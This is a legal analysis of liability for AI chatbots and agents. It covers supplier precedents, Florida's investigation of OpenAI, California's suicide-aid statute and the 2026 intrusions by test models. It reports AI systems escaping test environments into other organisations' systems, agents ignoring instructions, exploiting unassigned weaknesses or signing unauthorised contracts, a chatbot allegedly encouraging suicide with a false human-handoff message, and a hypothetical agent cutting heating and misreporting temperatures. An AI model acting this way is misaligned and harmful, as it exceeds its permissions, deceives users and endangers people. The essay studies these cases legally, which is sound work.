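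### Suppliers before the Supreme Court

Between 2023 and 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected three attempts to hold large suppliers liable for their customers' wrongs. None of the cases concerned AI, but each defendant sold something lawful to a great many people and knew that some would abuse it.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man who died in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They alleged that ISIS had used the platforms for years to recruit members and raise money, that the companies knew this, and that their algorithms had recommended the group's posts. A federal statute allows victims of terrorism to sue anyone who knowingly provides substantial assistance. The Court read the statute to require conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. Judges consider knowledge and assistance together,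 so a defendant who gave only minor or indirect help is liable only if its state of mind was more culpable.

The companies had treated ISIS much like any other user, and their algorithms matched posts to readers regardless of content. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, Fisher (2023) quotes the Court's conclusion that the companies had not "intentionally provided any substantial aid" to the attack. The family had not alleged that the gunman used the platforms to plan it.

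A suit over a chatbot could supply that missing link, since Ikner allegedly did use ChatGPT while planning his attack. ChatGPT also wrote its answers for him, whereas a recommendation algorithm passes on what other people have written. That help was more direct than anything in *Taamneh*, which strengthens the plaintiff's case on assistance. But if no employee saw the conversation, the case on knowledge is no stronger, because OpenAI knew as little about Ikner's plan as Twitter knew about the nightclub attack.

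In the second case, *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they supplied dealers who they knew were selling illegally to traffickers for the drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun manufacturers from most such suits, so Mexico had to show that the manufacturers had aided and abetted the dealers' crimes. Justice Kagan accepted that some illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. Mexico still lost, because it had not plausibly alleged that they wanted those sales and acted to bring them about. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) highlights Kagan's remark that a manufacturer is not an accomplice to every independent retailer "whom it fails to make follow the law".

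Mexico also objected that the manufacturers had not imposed stricter controls on dealers or made serial numbers harder to remove. Kagan treated these as failures to act, which rarely amount to aiding and abetting. A chatbot company's failure to install a better filter looks similar. It may breach the duty of care, but it is poor evidence that the company wanted a user to commit a crime.

In a separate opinion, Justice Jackson wrote that the core flaw in the suit was that Mexico had not identified the dealers who committed the underlying crimes or tied its claims to particular violations (Howe, *Justices reject Mexico’s suit*). Plaintiffs in the chatbot cases can usually avoid this objection because they know who the user was and have the transcript.

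The most recent decision is probably the most favourable to AI companies. Sony and other record labels sued Cox, an internet provider, because its subscribers were sharing pirated music. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* records that Cox received more than 160,000 notices of infringement and responded with warnings and suspensions. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion, but in March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, the Court held that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service for infringement. A copyright owner can show that intent by proving either that the provider induced the infringement or that it sold a service tailored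 to it.

Continuing to serve known infringers was not enough for liability. Ochoa notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that the majority seemingly rejected an older standard under which knowledge plus a material contribution was sufficient. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but would have kept other routes to liability, as AIPLA explains in *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

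A general-purpose model has too many lawful uses to count as tailored to crime. Whether the company induced the crime is less clear, because a chatbot, unlike an internet connection, may itself encourage the user. But copyright law treats inducement as evidence of what the company intended. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the evidence included advertising aimed at former users of Napster, a file-sharing service notorious for piracy. If a chatbot praises a user's plan to pirate a film, that is evidence of its developer's intent only if the developer trained it to praise such plans.

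*Cox* is a copyright decision, and courts may not extend it to violence. An internet provider that cuts off a subscriber may cut off a whole household because one person downloaded songs, and it normally doesn't see the contents of the data it carries. An AI company that has read a user's plan to kill somebody knows much more and has a much stronger reason to act.

*Smith & Wesson* is more relevant to criminal law because the Court applied the federal criminal law of complicity, even though Mexico's suit was civil. The decision does not bind a state that defines complicity differently. Even so, a prosecutor who charged an AI company as an accomplice would have to explain why the company's general knowledge of misuse was worse than the gun manufacturers'.

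### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

On 21 April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the university shooting, after prosecutors reviewed Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) bases the theory on Florida's law of principals, under which anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime that someone then commits or attempts may be as guilty as the person who carried it out.

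The state subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm others or themselves, and on reporting crimes to the police. It also asked for the company's public statements about the attack, and for organisation charts and lists of ChatGPT staff on three dates, the last of which was the day of the shooting.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime", according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*. The company called ChatGPT a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes, and said it had contacted the authorities after the shooting to share information about the suspect's account.

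Uthmeier later widened the investigation to include the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida. The suspect allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body and whether neighbours could hear a gunshot. In September 2026, the attorney general was still asking what "intentionality" was behind the chatbot's design and how much executives had known, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). He also proposed a new law on corporate liability for AI-assisted crimes, which suggests some doubt that existing law is enough.

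As of early December 2026, there were no reported charges against OpenAI. Ikner's trial will not begin until 8 June 2027, according to WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*. Prosecutors can charge an accomplice before convicting him, but they would have to prove his crime in the accomplice's case too.

### Whose mind supplies the intent?

The attorney general's summary of the law of principals leaves out the required mental state. Florida's standard jury instruction requires that the defendant had a conscious intent that the criminal act be done and did or said something intended to help or encourage it.

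Suppose a person had been answering Ikner's questions, remembered the months of earlier messages, and still answered him on the day of the attack. A prosecutor might well bring charges, and a jury could infer that someone who kept helping after noticing the pattern wanted the attack to happen. But the person might have failed to connect the messages, or might have answered out of indifference, and neither would satisfy the jury instruction. The attorney general's claim is therefore plausible as a prediction about charges but much less certain as a prediction about convictions.

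A larger problem is that imagining a person in ChatGPT's place adds a mind that could have formed the intent. In the real case, a prosecutor has to find that intent somewhere else.

Ikner's intent is not enough to make OpenAI an accomplice, because an accomplice must have a guilty mind of its own. The model's apparent intent is not enough either. In The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), Uthmeier himself acknowledges that "a chatbot cannot be charged". Even if a court treated the transcript as a record of something like intent, no established rule would transfer that intent to OpenAI.

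That leaves OpenAI's employees, since a company's guilt usually depends on what its employees did and thought. Joshi does not allege that any of them knew about Ikner. The subpoenaed policies could show that OpenAI expected some users to make threats, but gun manufacturers also expect some of their guns to reach criminals. None of the listed records would directly show what an employee knew about Ikner. A log showing that a reviewer had read his messages and left the account open would help the prosecution far more than an organisation chart.

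Uthmeier has described a broader basis for blame. At the April press conference, he said the investigation would look at who "should have done what", and that people should answer for it if they "knew that this type of dangerous behavior might take place" and carried on for profit. He was describing negligence and recklessness, which might fit a charge of manslaughter by culpable negligence, a crime that does not require intent to kill. But prosecutors would then have to prove that the company's conduct caused the deaths, a difficulty that complicity avoids.

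He has also argued that Ikner's questions should at least have triggered a warning to the police. But an omission normally makes someone an accomplice only if the law required them to act, as it requires a police officer to stop a beating. Florida has been reluctant to impose a duty to warn, so it would be difficult to base a murder charge on this argument.

### Deliberately aiding a suicide

Several plaintiffs in California rely on section 401 of the state's Penal Code, under which anyone who "deliberately aids, advises, or encourages another to commit suicide" is guilty of a felony. The petition that the Superior Court of California granted in the ChatGPT cases cites section 401 alongside the state's involuntary manslaughter statute.

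The plaintiffs cannot prosecute anybody, but a criminal statute can help their civil case. California law presumes that a defendant was negligent if it violated a statute meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred. Proof of deliberate wrongdoing would also strengthen a claim for punitive damages.

The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23, plead deliberate aid as a separate claim. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to act as an unlicensed therapist and to stay engaged with suicidal users rather than end the conversation. They also allege that ChatGPT praised their son's preparations, repeatedly asked whether he was "ready" during a four-hour exchange just before his death, and displayed a message that it was handing him over to a human when no human was there.

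If a friend had sent Shamblin those messages, the case under section 401 would be strong. OpenAI's position is different because its employees made their decisions long before the conversation. The statute requires deliberate aid to suicide, and deliberately training a model to be warm and engaging does not by itself meet that requirement.

California precedent does not help the families either. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents sued over the suicide of their 19-year-old son, who had been listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. An appeals court rejected their argument under section 401, partly because Osbourne and the record company had not directly participated in the son's suicide. In *In re Ryan N.* (2001), another appeals court read the section as covering active and intentional participation in a particular suicide. A team training a model, like a record company, does not have a particular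 person in mind.

Still, ChatGPT differs from both a record and a video game because it was allegedly responding to Shamblin as he prepared to die. This makes the model's contribution much more direct, but it does not show that anyone decided to encourage him.

The false handoff message may be the families' best evidence, depending on where it came from. If the model made it up, it was a malfunction, which better suits a product liability or negligence claim. If OpenAI's staff wrote it knowing that no human would take over, somebody at the company chose to mislead users in a crisis. That person probably wanted to reassure them, but the choice would then be closer to recklessness than to deliberate aid. An internal document showing that staff had seen the model encouraging suicide and kept the behaviour because it increased usage would help the families much more. It would prove that the company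 knowingly tolerated the encouragement, although OpenAI could still argue that *Ryan N.* requires an intention directed at one person.

The First Amendment may narrow the section further. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), a former nurse had used the internet to persuade strangers to kill themselves. Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down the parts of a similar statute that covered encouraging and advising suicide, but upheld the ban on assisting it, which can include giving instructions. A California court could disagree, but if it followed Minnesota, the families would have to focus on practical information about methods and rely less on praise and romantic language.

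Training choices alone therefore seem unlikely to count as deliberate aid. That would not end the suits, because the same allegations support claims of defective design and negligence.

### What would be enough

A company faces the most legal risk when an employee learns of a particular user's plan and the company keeps serving that user. The April 2026 stalking case, in which OpenAI allegedly restored an account after an employee had reviewed it, comes closest to this. If the reviewer understood that the user was harassing people and that ChatGPT was writing the material, a court could find knowing and substantial assistance. Under *Cox*, continued service would not be enough in a copyright case, but OpenAI allegedly had far more specific knowledge than Cox did. A criminal charge would be harder to prove in a state that requires purpose, because the reviewer may only have misjudged the risk.

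The Tumbler Ridge shooting in British Columbia is a weaker example. Michigan Public cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI employees were alarmed enough by the attacker to consider calling the police, and that the company decided not to. But OpenAI banned the attacker's account, and the attacker opened another undetected. Unless somebody at OpenAI connected the two accounts, the company was not knowingly helping the person it had banned.

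A company cannot always protect itself by choosing not to find out what a user is doing. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court applied the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats a defendant as knowing a fact if it believed there was a high probability that the fact was true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An AI company might meet this test if it received an alert that a user was planning a kidnapping, and a manager told the reviewers not to open the conversation so that nobody would have to know. A company that does not read private conversations at all has no particular suspicion to avoid confirming, so its policy might be careless but would not amount to knowledge of any one crime.

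Marketing can prove intent even if the company never learns who its customers are. In 2023, sellers on criminal forums advertised WormGPT, a chatbot for writing scam emails and malware. Someone who markets a tool for fraud wants customers to use it that way, and this intent does not require knowing which bank they will imitate. The sellers reportedly built WormGPT on an openly available language model. That model's developer supplied the most important component but did not intend to help with fraud, and so would not be an accomplice.

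Prices and sales records can have a similar effect. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a mail-order drug company that sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than a legitimate practice could need and offered discounts for bulk orders. An AI company might face similar liability if it gave a special discount to a customer whose only visible activity was generating thousands of fake invoices.

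### Complicity in the heating case

In version A, the landlord orders the agent to cut the heating so that the tenant will leave. Some states make it a crime to force a tenant out by shutting off utilities, so the landlord may be guilty of that as well as of any offence based on the injury. The deployer helped, since its service turned off the heat. But knowing that some landlords would abuse the agent is not enough to make it an accomplice, just as similar knowledge was not enough to make the gun manufacturers accomplices.

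If an employee of the deployer read the order and left the service running, the tenant could argue that the company knowingly gave substantial assistance, and a prosecutor in a state like Washington could argue that knowledge was enough for complicity. In a state that requires purpose, the prosecutor would also need evidence of it, such as a contract that paid the deployer a bonus for every apartment that became vacant. Unless the developer also saw the order, it is safer than the deployer in all these situations because it supplied a general-purpose model and had no dealings with this landlord.

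In version C, the landlord tells the agent to get the tenant out by any means, and the agent decides to turn off the heating. An employee who read the landlord's order would know that he wanted the apartment empty, but not that anyone was going to turn off the heating. If the employee also saw the agent's plan before it acted, the company would know about the danger, but a prosecutor would still have to identify whose crime the company had helped. The agent cannot commit a crime. The landlord might have committed one if he expected something unlawful or consciously ignored the risk of it, but he had not chosen a method that the company could knowingly support. The model contributed more to the harm in version C than in version A, yet the companies are less likely to be accomplices because the human had planned less of what they would be assisting.

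## Who commits the crime when an agent breaks the law unasked?

A company can be an accomplice only if someone else commits a crime. In version B of the heating case, the landlord asks for lower bills and the agent leaves a tenant to freeze, so there may be no crime to assist. Yet a caretaker who did the same, knowing the tenant was at home, could well face prosecution.

### A guilty act and a guilty mind

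Most crimes require a guilty act and a guilty mind at the same time. Suppose a woman plans on Monday to run over and kill her brother-in-law, gives up the idea, and kills him by accident with her car on Friday. She has not murdered him, because she no longer intended to kill him when she hit him.

When an agent breaks the law unasked, the party that commits the act is not the one that can have a guilty mind. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later finds that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme. The agent organised the scheme, but it is not a legal person and cannot have a guilty mind in law. The user can have a guilty mind, but in this case only wanted to get rich.

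Criminal law has long been able to connect one party's intent to another's act. In *Saunders and Archer*, an English case from the 1570s, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. Not knowing it was poisoned, she gave it to their child, who died. The husband was guilty of murder, but his wife was not. Lawyers call someone in her position an innocent agent. Another example is a courier who delivers drugs, honestly believing that the parcel contains shoes.

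Strictly, an innocent agent is a human being, so an AI agent does not qualify. The law still treats a user who intends the crime, such as the landlord in version A, like anyone else who uses a tool to commit one. A federal statute also punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if he did it himself.

None of this makes the user in the pyramid scheme liable, because he has no criminal intent to combine with the agent's act. Liability is also difficult to establish if the user intends one crime and the agent commits another. Suppose a user tells an agent to steal a rival's customer list, and it also destroys the rival's records. Krook suggests that the user would be liable if he foresaw the further crime as possible. That suggestion relies on an older English rule that the UK Supreme Court abandoned in *R v Jogee* (2016). Foresight is now only evidence from which a jury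 may infer that an accomplice intended the further crime.

### Users who ignore the risk

A prosecutor who cannot prove intent may still be able to prove recklessness, which is enough for some offences. Under the *Model Penal Code*, these include causing bodily injury, and endangering someone's life even if nobody gets hurt. Fraud usually requires an intent to deceive or defraud, so a reckless user might be guilty if his agent injures somebody but not if it swindles them.

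Criminal negligence is easier to prove, but it is enough for only a few offences, mainly forms of homicide. Prosecutors can therefore rarely rely on it if the victim survives.

Much then depends on what a user could foresee. Krook points out that a user who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will write and send one, so the user might be liable in a civil suit if the email is defamatory. An agent that makes hundreds of decisions after a single instruction is much harder to predict. Krook expects users to foresee more as the dangers of agents become common knowledge.

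Common knowledge supports a finding of negligence better than one of recklessness, because recklessness depends on what the particular user realised. The most useful evidence of recklessness will often be an earlier incident. If the user had read a log showing that the agent lied to a supplier, and then left it running with the same instructions, he could hardly claim he hadn't realised it might act dishonestly.

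### Agents that hire people

Krook is most concerned about agents that enlist humans. Agents can already hire people through online labour platforms, including RentAHuman, which exists for this purpose. In a listing from February 2026, an agent offered to pay somebody to bring its user a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona. In Krook's example of a pyramid scheme, the agent hires people to set up the company and organise its meetings, so the crime can involve physical acts without robots.

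The hired people, whom Krook calls taskers, are liable only if they know enough about the crime. Someone who rents a van for a stranger usually doesn't know enough, but if he suspects a robbery and deliberately avoids asking, a court may treat him as knowing. Taskers who don't know about the crime are innocent agents, and responsibility would normally pass to whoever planned it. Here the planner is an AI agent, and there may be no human behind it with a guilty mind.

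Krook works through five scenarios, each with a user, an agent, a developer and a tasker. Of the 20 outcomes, Krook counts one where the party is clearly liable, ten where liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine where the party is not liable. The count somewhat exaggerates the liability gap, because five of the nine are the AI agent, which could never have been a defendant. But in the pyramid scheme scenario, neither the user nor the developer is liable, and the taskers may not be either.

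Krook thinks developers will be especially hard to hold responsible when many agents interact, because nobody can foresee all the combinations. That seems too generous to developers, at least in negligence. If a developer's own tests show that its agents commit fraud when told to maximise profits, it does not matter much that the developer could not foresee which agent would recruit which.

To close the gap, Krook proposes strict liability for users and taskers where the risk is common knowledge. One model is the UK's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous animal may be liable without fault. But that Act provides compensation, not punishment. A similar criminal rule could convict a courier for delivering an illegal parcel for an agent he did not build or instruct, which would be harsh.

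### Finding a guilty mind in a company

In the United States, companies generally commit crimes through their employees. Mukherjee and Chang trace the federal rule to *New York Central v. United States* (1909), in which the Supreme Court upheld a railway company's criminal liability for its employees' acts. A prosecutor must prove that an employee committed the offence with the required mental state, while acting within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

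Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that an AI system has no intent that a company could take on. The analogy between an AI agent and an employee is therefore weaker in criminal law than in tort, where a court might accept the agent's behaviour as a substitute for intent.

The traditional English rule is narrower still. A person's mental state counts as the company's only if they are senior enough to represent its "controlling mind and will", which in practice means a few directors and senior managers. Since 2023, companies have also been liable for economic crimes committed by a wider group of senior managers. A junior engineer who knowingly lets an agent attack a rival might make an American company guilty but not a British one.

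Sometimes no single employee knows enough to make the company guilty. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report 31 large cash withdrawals by one customer. A federal appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew to decide what the bank knew. At an AI company, one engineer might know that an agent had access to the internet, while another knew that it was attacking everything it could reach. Together, they would know that outside systems were in danger.

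Collective knowledge is most useful to prosecutors for offences that require only knowledge. Several innocent states of mind do not add up to an intention, and courts have been reluctant to combine employees' knowledge to prove intent.

Krook prefers an Australian idea called systems intentionality, which infers a company's state of mind from its policies and practices. It draws on *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), a civil case about a college that had removed safeguards from its enrolment process. Under this approach, a developer that routinely skipped safety tests could be reckless even if no individual employee was. That suits AI development well, where failures often result from a process many people shared. But Krook accepts that it would require changes to the law, and a legislature would have to decide how bad a process must be to count as a crime.

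### Offences that do not need intent

Regulatory offences often require no proof of a guilty mind. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rats in a warehouse. The prosecutor had to prove that he had the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct the problem and had failed to do so, but not that he intended the violation.

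American law has no general offence of this kind for AI agents, but Britain has one that might apply to some of them. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, a business must protect the public from risks created by its work, so far as is reasonably practicable. If the prosecutor proves that the business exposed somebody to such a risk, the business must show that it did everything reasonably practicable to prevent it.

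Failure-to-prevent offences punish a company for not stopping somebody else's crime. Under a UK offence that took effect in September 2025, a large organisation is guilty if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud to benefit it or its clients. The prosecutor does not have to prove that any manager knew about the fraud. The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or if it was reasonable to have none.

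To convict a company of failing to prevent fraud, the prosecutor must prove that an associated *person* committed the fraud. An employer may be guilty if a human salesman lies to customers, but if an AI agent tells the same lies and no human intended them, there is no underlying fraud for the company to have failed to prevent. Parliament could change that by basing the offence on what the system did.

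### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three other organisations. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's alert, notes that OpenAI had run its test with reduced safeguards. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that left some test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access. There is no public evidence that anyone at either company told a model to enter those systems.

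The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The models did access computers without authorisation, so the difficulty is finding someone who did so intentionally.

Perplexity's browser has an AI assistant that shops on Amazon at a user's request, and Amazon sued to keep it out. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, decided on 4 August, a federal appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed because the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", according to EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case. The law firm ZwillGen reads the decision to mean that an AI agent cannot form the intent that the CFAA requires.

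The models therefore did not commit the crime. The next candidates are their operators, who in these tests worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, with no outside customer to blame. *Perplexity* may help to identify who used the tool, but it does not show that the user intended the tool to go where it went. Perplexity's users wanted the assistant to go to Amazon, while the testers apparently wanted their models to stay where they were.

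Cohen and colleagues suggest relying on recklessness. One part of the CFAA covers a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. Cohen and colleagues argue that switching off a powerful model's safeguards while it has some connection to the outside world could be reckless. It could be, but recklessness in that provision applies to the damage. A prosecutor would still have to prove intentional access, which seems to be missing.

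Their precedents have the same weakness. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program had crippled computers across the early internet. He had not meant to cause the damage, but he had meant the program to get into other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a civil case, the company had deliberately sent its customers' cars a software update that allegedly damaged the cars. These cases would be much closer precedents if OpenAI had sent its models to Hugging Face to look around and they had broken something.

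The evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the danger is better. According to *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a May 2026 paper co-written by people at OpenAI and other organisations had documented models looking for weaknesses other than the ones assigned to them. GPT-5.5 succeeded 210 times in those tests, but 90 of these successes did not count because it had used a different weakness. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that, also in May, thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website.

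Those warnings would help a plaintiff in a negligence suit, and might also support a charge based on recklessness, if the offence allowed one. They would not by themselves prove intent, because a person can know that a dog has escaped twice without intending its third escape. Intent would be easier to prove if somebody at the company had noticed that the models were inside another organisation's systems and let them continue.

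A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology makes a similar allegation in a civil suit filed against OpenAI in California in September. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control before the Hugging Face breach. California's hacking statute is broader than the CFAA because it covers anyone who knowingly "causes to be accessed" a computer without permission. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that the suit relies on a new California law that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. That law may deprive OpenAI of a defence, but the nonprofit still has to prove knowledge. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

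Based on the public facts, probably nobody intentionally accessed these computers. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes a general consensus that CFAA violations are unlikely, partly because no human decided to break in. Ahmed Ghappour, a computer-law scholar quoted in Sumsub (2026), finds negligence and product liability more interesting than hacking law when nobody specifically directed the agent.

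### The official response

*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports an inquiry by California's attorney general but no criminal charges as of mid-October. Hugging Face contacted law enforcement when it detected the intrusion, according to Above the Law. A June 2026 executive order, discussed by Cohen and colleagues, had already directed the US Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to hack. But an executive order cannot remove the statute's intent requirement.

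The European Commission is using a regulatory law, the AI Act. In October 2026, its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that, by early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent the requests and was still assessing the replies.

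The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover for negligent as well as intentional breaches, so the Commission does not have to show that anyone meant to enter Hugging Face's systems. The companies' better argument is that the Act exempts research, and both sets of incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act extends that far. If they are right, the escape might fall outside the Act because the companies had not yet released the models, even though the organisations the models entered had no part in the research.

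### Should the law punish the AI system?

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch consider a more radical solution, which is to convict the AI system itself of "hard AI crimes", for which no human deserves criminal punishment. A conviction could publicly condemn the wrong and give its victims some satisfaction. It could also deter developers and owners, who would lose a valuable system if a court ordered its destruction. Abbott and Sarch do not think the idea is incoherent, because the law already punishes companies, which have no minds apart from those of their staff.

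Abbott and Sarch nevertheless reject punishing AI systems, because it would probably require some form of legal personhood, with serious drawbacks and side effects. They would rather make modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people and perhaps expand civil liability. A law could, for example, require a named person to take responsibility for a particular system.

Krook's objections to punishing the agent are more practical. If a court punishes one running copy of a model, the user can open a new chat and start again. Punishing the whole model would also shut down millions of copies that did nothing wrong. An agent has no body to imprison, and any money it controls belongs to someone else, who would end up paying the fine.

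Some people seem willing to blame machines. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in hypothetical civil cases, and 36% assigned some fault to the AI system. Convicting the AI of a crime might satisfy people like these, but that could be a reason against it, since a developer would presumably be happy for a court to blame an outdated model instead of the developer. Withdrawing or retraining a dangerous model may be sensible, but a regulator could order either without putting the model on trial.

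### Crime in versions B and C

In version B, the landlord who wanted lower bills has probably committed no crime. Innocent agency does not apply because he did not intend to harm the tenant. If he had seen the agent leave another occupied apartment without heat the week before and had changed nothing, he might be reckless, which could be enough for an offence based on the tenant's injury. He is not guilty of fraud over the false temperature reports because he did not know about them.

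The deployer's guilt in version B would depend on what its staff knew. An employee who saw that an occupied apartment was close to freezing and ignored the alert might be reckless, and an American prosecutor could try to attribute that recklessness to the company. If nobody saw the alert, combining employees' knowledge would not help the prosecutor much. A British prosecutor could avoid these difficulties by charging the deployer with the health and safety offence. The deployer would then have to explain why it was not reasonably practicable to set a minimum temperature, which would be hard if the setting was cheap.

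The landlord in version C is much more exposed to criminal liability, because he told the agent to get the tenant out by any means. If he expected it to use an unlawful method, a prosecutor could treat the agent as his tool. If he only realised that it might do something dangerous, he was reckless, which may be enough for an assault but not for an offence that requires intent to cut off her heat. He might say he expected a stern letter, but a jury could reasonably doubt that if he had already sent three letters and the agent had told him there were no legal grounds to evict her.

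## How is the loss divided when user and model both contributed?

A criminal court has to convict or acquit each defendant, but a civil jury can split a loss between several parties. In version C of the heating case, the landlord told the agent to get the tenant out by any means, and the agent chose to cut the heating. To divide the tenant's $200,000 loss, a jury would need to know how much of the plan came from the landlord and how much from the agent.

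### Who supplied the plan

The best evidence is usually the log of what the user typed, what the model answered and what it then did. If the landlord mentioned the radiators in his instruction, the plan was largely his. If the heating first comes up in the agent's working notes, the method came from the agent, although the landlord may have approved it later.

Even a complete log can leave room for argument. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company gave the court the full chat transcripts under seal, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI says the transcripts show Adam Raine disguising his intentions to get around the safety filters, which his family disputes. If a user tells a chatbot that he is asking about suicide for a novel, it matters whether he thought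 of that excuse himself or the chatbot suggested it. A log can show which of them raised it first, but it is much less useful for deciding whether he really was writing a novel.

### The interaction-based framework

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a method for reading these logs. The method draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains intentional action in terms of plans that people form and carry out over time. When two people act together, their plans have to fit together. AI agents imitate this shared planning well enough that users trust them and stop checking, though Yao does not claim that they share plans in the full sense. A court using the method would look for the point where the agent departed from what the user had authorised.

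Yao distinguishes three kinds of interaction and matches each to existing law:

- Pure tool use: the user controls every step, as with a calculator. Ordinary product law applies.
- Collaborative planning: the user and the agent divide the planning. If the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose client is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. If the AI gives advice and the user carries it out, the user resembles a professional relying on a consultant, who must check the advice but can blame a consultant who hid how uncertain it was.
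- Autonomous drift: the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it. An employer stops being vicariously liable when an employee abandons the job for purposes of his own, which lawyers call a "frolic". Yao would release the user in the same way and hold the developer strictly liable for a design defect.

One incident can include several of these, so a court would classify the harmful step rather than the whole conversation. Yao suggests checking the log for four things: whether a human set an overall goal, whether recorded subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent took a high-risk step without confirmation. A step with no such connection to the goal is drift, while a connected step is collaborative planning even if the user never authorised it.

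One of Yao's cases comes from the *New York Times*, which reported in March 2026 that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). The organisers threatened to bar him when he said he could not pay, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. The sponsorship was a means to Heyneman's goal, so this was collaborative planning. Yao would mainly blame whichever company failed to include a spending cap or a confirmation step, unless Heyneman had knowingly let the agent sign contracts.

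In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers acted on ChatGPT's advice and filed a brief citing court decisions that it had invented. Yao thinks the developer could be liable for negligent misrepresentation if the interface presented the citations as real authorities, with no warning. If the interface labelled them as unverified, the lawyers are mostly to blame.

Another case, modelled on *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerns a companion chatbot that gradually starts encouraging self-harm without the user asking for it. Yao classifies this as drift, so the developer is liable and the user is not at fault.

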